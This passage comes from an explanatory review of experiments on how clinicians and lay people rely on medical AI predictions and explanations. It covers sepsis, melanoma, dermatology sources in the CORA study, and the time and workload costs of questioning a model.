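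Even a small shift towards the AI could matter to a patient. The typical revision was 4 percentage points, and the odds of admission to intensive care were 1.16 times as high for each additional point of estimated survival. If the link is causal, a 4-point increase would raise a patient's chance of admission from 50% to 64% (1.16⁴ ≈ 1.8 times the odds). The study didn't compare the estimates with what happened to the patients, so it can't show whether the AI made them more accurate.

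### Explanations written by a language model

People may find a fluent paragraph harder to dismiss than a chart with random values. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them.

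The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's prediction and confidence. The other three each added a heatmap of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The last column of the table applies the break-even calculation from the invented example to each display.

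| Display | Change in accuracy when AI was right (points) | Change when AI was wrong (points) | AI accuracy needed to help overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

Written reasons produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The AI was usually right, so their overall gain was 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction. Richer explanations made people follow the AI more, but the last column hardly changes between displays, which means people did not get noticeably better at telling when to follow it.

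GPT-4V rarely invented a feature that wasn't in the photograph. More often, it applied the standard warning signs of melanoma to ambiguous features. For one harmless mole that the AI had classified as melanoma, it wrote that one half did not match the other, which was plausible but misleading. The researchers' instructions may also have made its tone more confident, and a newer model might write differently.

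In a second experiment, 153 primary-care physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them from the AI's errors.

The figures do not fully support that conclusion, because someone who is right only 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on it too much, but her score for that case would still be zero. The melanoma task had only two possible answers and the public got 70% right alone, so bad advice could lower their accuracy far more visibly.

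A comparison with 320 medical students on the same photographs is fairer. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. However, this definition includes people who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes, so less skilled participants will often meet it without deferring.

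Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the research, that clinicians did best with a bare prediction. In the paper, their gain was 8.1 points smaller with written reasons than with the bare prediction, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.27). Written reasons did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy, raising the correlation between the two from 0.08 without AI to 0.49.

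Some participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and others answered first. Final accuracy was about the same either way, but among physicians with written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. Zewe reports a suggestion that software ask users for their own diagnosis before offering one. This is sensible for assessing a photograph in a clinic, but a sepsis alarm has to alert physicians who haven't yet considered sepsis.

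### Checking the sources and still being wrong

A user who doubts a written answer can check its sources. Chanda and colleagues tested whether this helps. They used CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports to answer questions about skin disease, and links to what it finds. The study gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians gave an answer, read CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and then gave a final answer.

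The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. These rates varied greatly depending on what the physicians thought of the sources.

| Situation | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
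|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row is worrying because these physicians did what a careful user should do. They opened the sources, compared them with the model's answer and decided that the sources supported it. As a result, in 15 of 23 cases they gave up their own correct answer.

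Checking was still useful on average. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found support for its answer and 66% of the time when they didn't. A supportive source is therefore a reason for confidence, but the answer may still be wrong.

The researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so the table can't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. And because everyone saw the sources, the study can't show how people would have responded to the same answers without them.

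### What reviews of many studies add

Reviews published in 2026 report mixed effects of explanations and contain little information about queries. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect the performance of clinicians using AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. The review counts studies without pooling their results, so small experiments count as much as large ones.

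Its findings on trust are more encouraging. In two studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI and their understanding of it. Explanations should lower trust in a wrong prediction, but this only helps if people then reject the prediction.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its included studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. Another, which the review considered the most rigorous, tested 118 non-experts and found that counterfactual explanations improved their understanding and trust more than two other methods did.

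Explanations can help specialists in some tasks. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless spots) of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, a statistically significant difference. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 22 did equally well and 20 did worse, so the average gain is a poor predictor of how any one of them would respond.

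Many developers don't test whether explanations affect decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside scans. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, two showed them to users, and none measured whether they influenced a clinical decision.

### Does questioning a model help people check it?

An interface that answers questions may encourage people to verify predictions, but checking more data doesn't always help them catch mistakes. The senior clinicians who used AICare inspected more of the data, and some spotted errors. The CORA physicians all examined the sources and were still misled by some of them. In the SepsisVision study, fewer people resisted the wrong prediction when they could query the model, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

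Confidence rose in both the SepsisVision and AICare studies without a clear gain in accuracy. Querying may create false confidence, because sensible answers can make a flawed model look sound. But the rise may also have little to do with querying. Physicians in the dermatology experiment also became more confident with heatmaps and written reasons, which they couldn't question, and a second opinion of any kind can be reassuring. Fredriksdotter and colleagues' abstract gives the rise in confidence for the interactive display but no matching figure for the fixed one.

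Which of these happens could depend on the clinician's experience. An intensive-care nurse who has seen hundreds of patients with sepsis knows roughly how the risk should change when lactate rises, so she can recognise a strange answer. A newcomer may learn what to expect from the model itself, and then she can't tell when its answers are strange. In the interactive version of SepsisVision, sepsis experience correlated strongly with resisting the wrong prediction (r = 0.82). The medical students' greater reliance on the dermatology AI is also consistent with this explanation.

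This reading seems the most plausible of the three, but the evidence for it is uneven. The Vienna physicians followed the AI's advice about equally whether or not they had completed their specialist training. The biased models in the JAMA trial misled practising clinicians. In Lee and Chew's stroke study, counterfactuals helped students tell right scores from wrong ones more than they helped experienced therapists. Experience may protect people mainly when it is in the specific judgement the model is making, and years since graduation are a crude measure of that experience.

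A better test would give everyone the same prediction and fixed explanation, and let a randomly chosen half also query the model. It would include enough wrong predictions to measure how often people resist them. It would also need many more participants than SepsisVision, which had ten. If 50% of less experienced clinicians resist a wrong prediction with the fixed explanation alone, and each sees one wrong prediction, the test would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% among those who can query the model.

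All the experiments described here used written cases, images or past records. In practice, clinicians can examine the patient, wait for another result or ask a colleague, and so might catch a mistake that they would miss on a screen. But they are also interrupted and have other patients to see, which could make them more likely to accept whatever the software suggests.

### Time and workload

Questioning a model takes time even when it doesn't change the decision. SepsisVision users took significantly longer with the interactive display, reported a higher workload and found it less usable. Lee and Chew's participants also took longer when they had counterfactuals to read.

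AICare's users reported a lower workload with it than without it (41.6 against 47.5 out of 100), which seems to contradict this. But without it they had a static summary of the record, and had to piece together months of blood tests themselves. An interactive chart can be less work than raw data and still be more work than a good fixed summary. AICare's usability score was only 63.9, and several clinicians complained that the risk curve became cluttered when they laid multiple test results over it.

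Average time per patient barely changed with AICare, at 118 seconds compared with 113 without it. Senior physicians took 18 seconds longer and juniors took 36 seconds less, but neither difference was statistically significant. A physician who spent an extra 18 seconds on each of 20 alerts in a shift would lose six minutes. That time would be well spent if it prevented one serious mistake, but wasted if the checking only made her more confident in decisions she would have made anyway.

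Participants in the SepsisVision study independently proposed combining the two displays, as some of the German heart-failure clinicians had. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple fixed display by default, with the interactive features available on request. This would spare most users the extra work. But less experienced clinicians may be the most likely to open those features, and they need the most help and seem the most likely to be misled by the answers. A trial of this design should therefore record who uses the interactive features.
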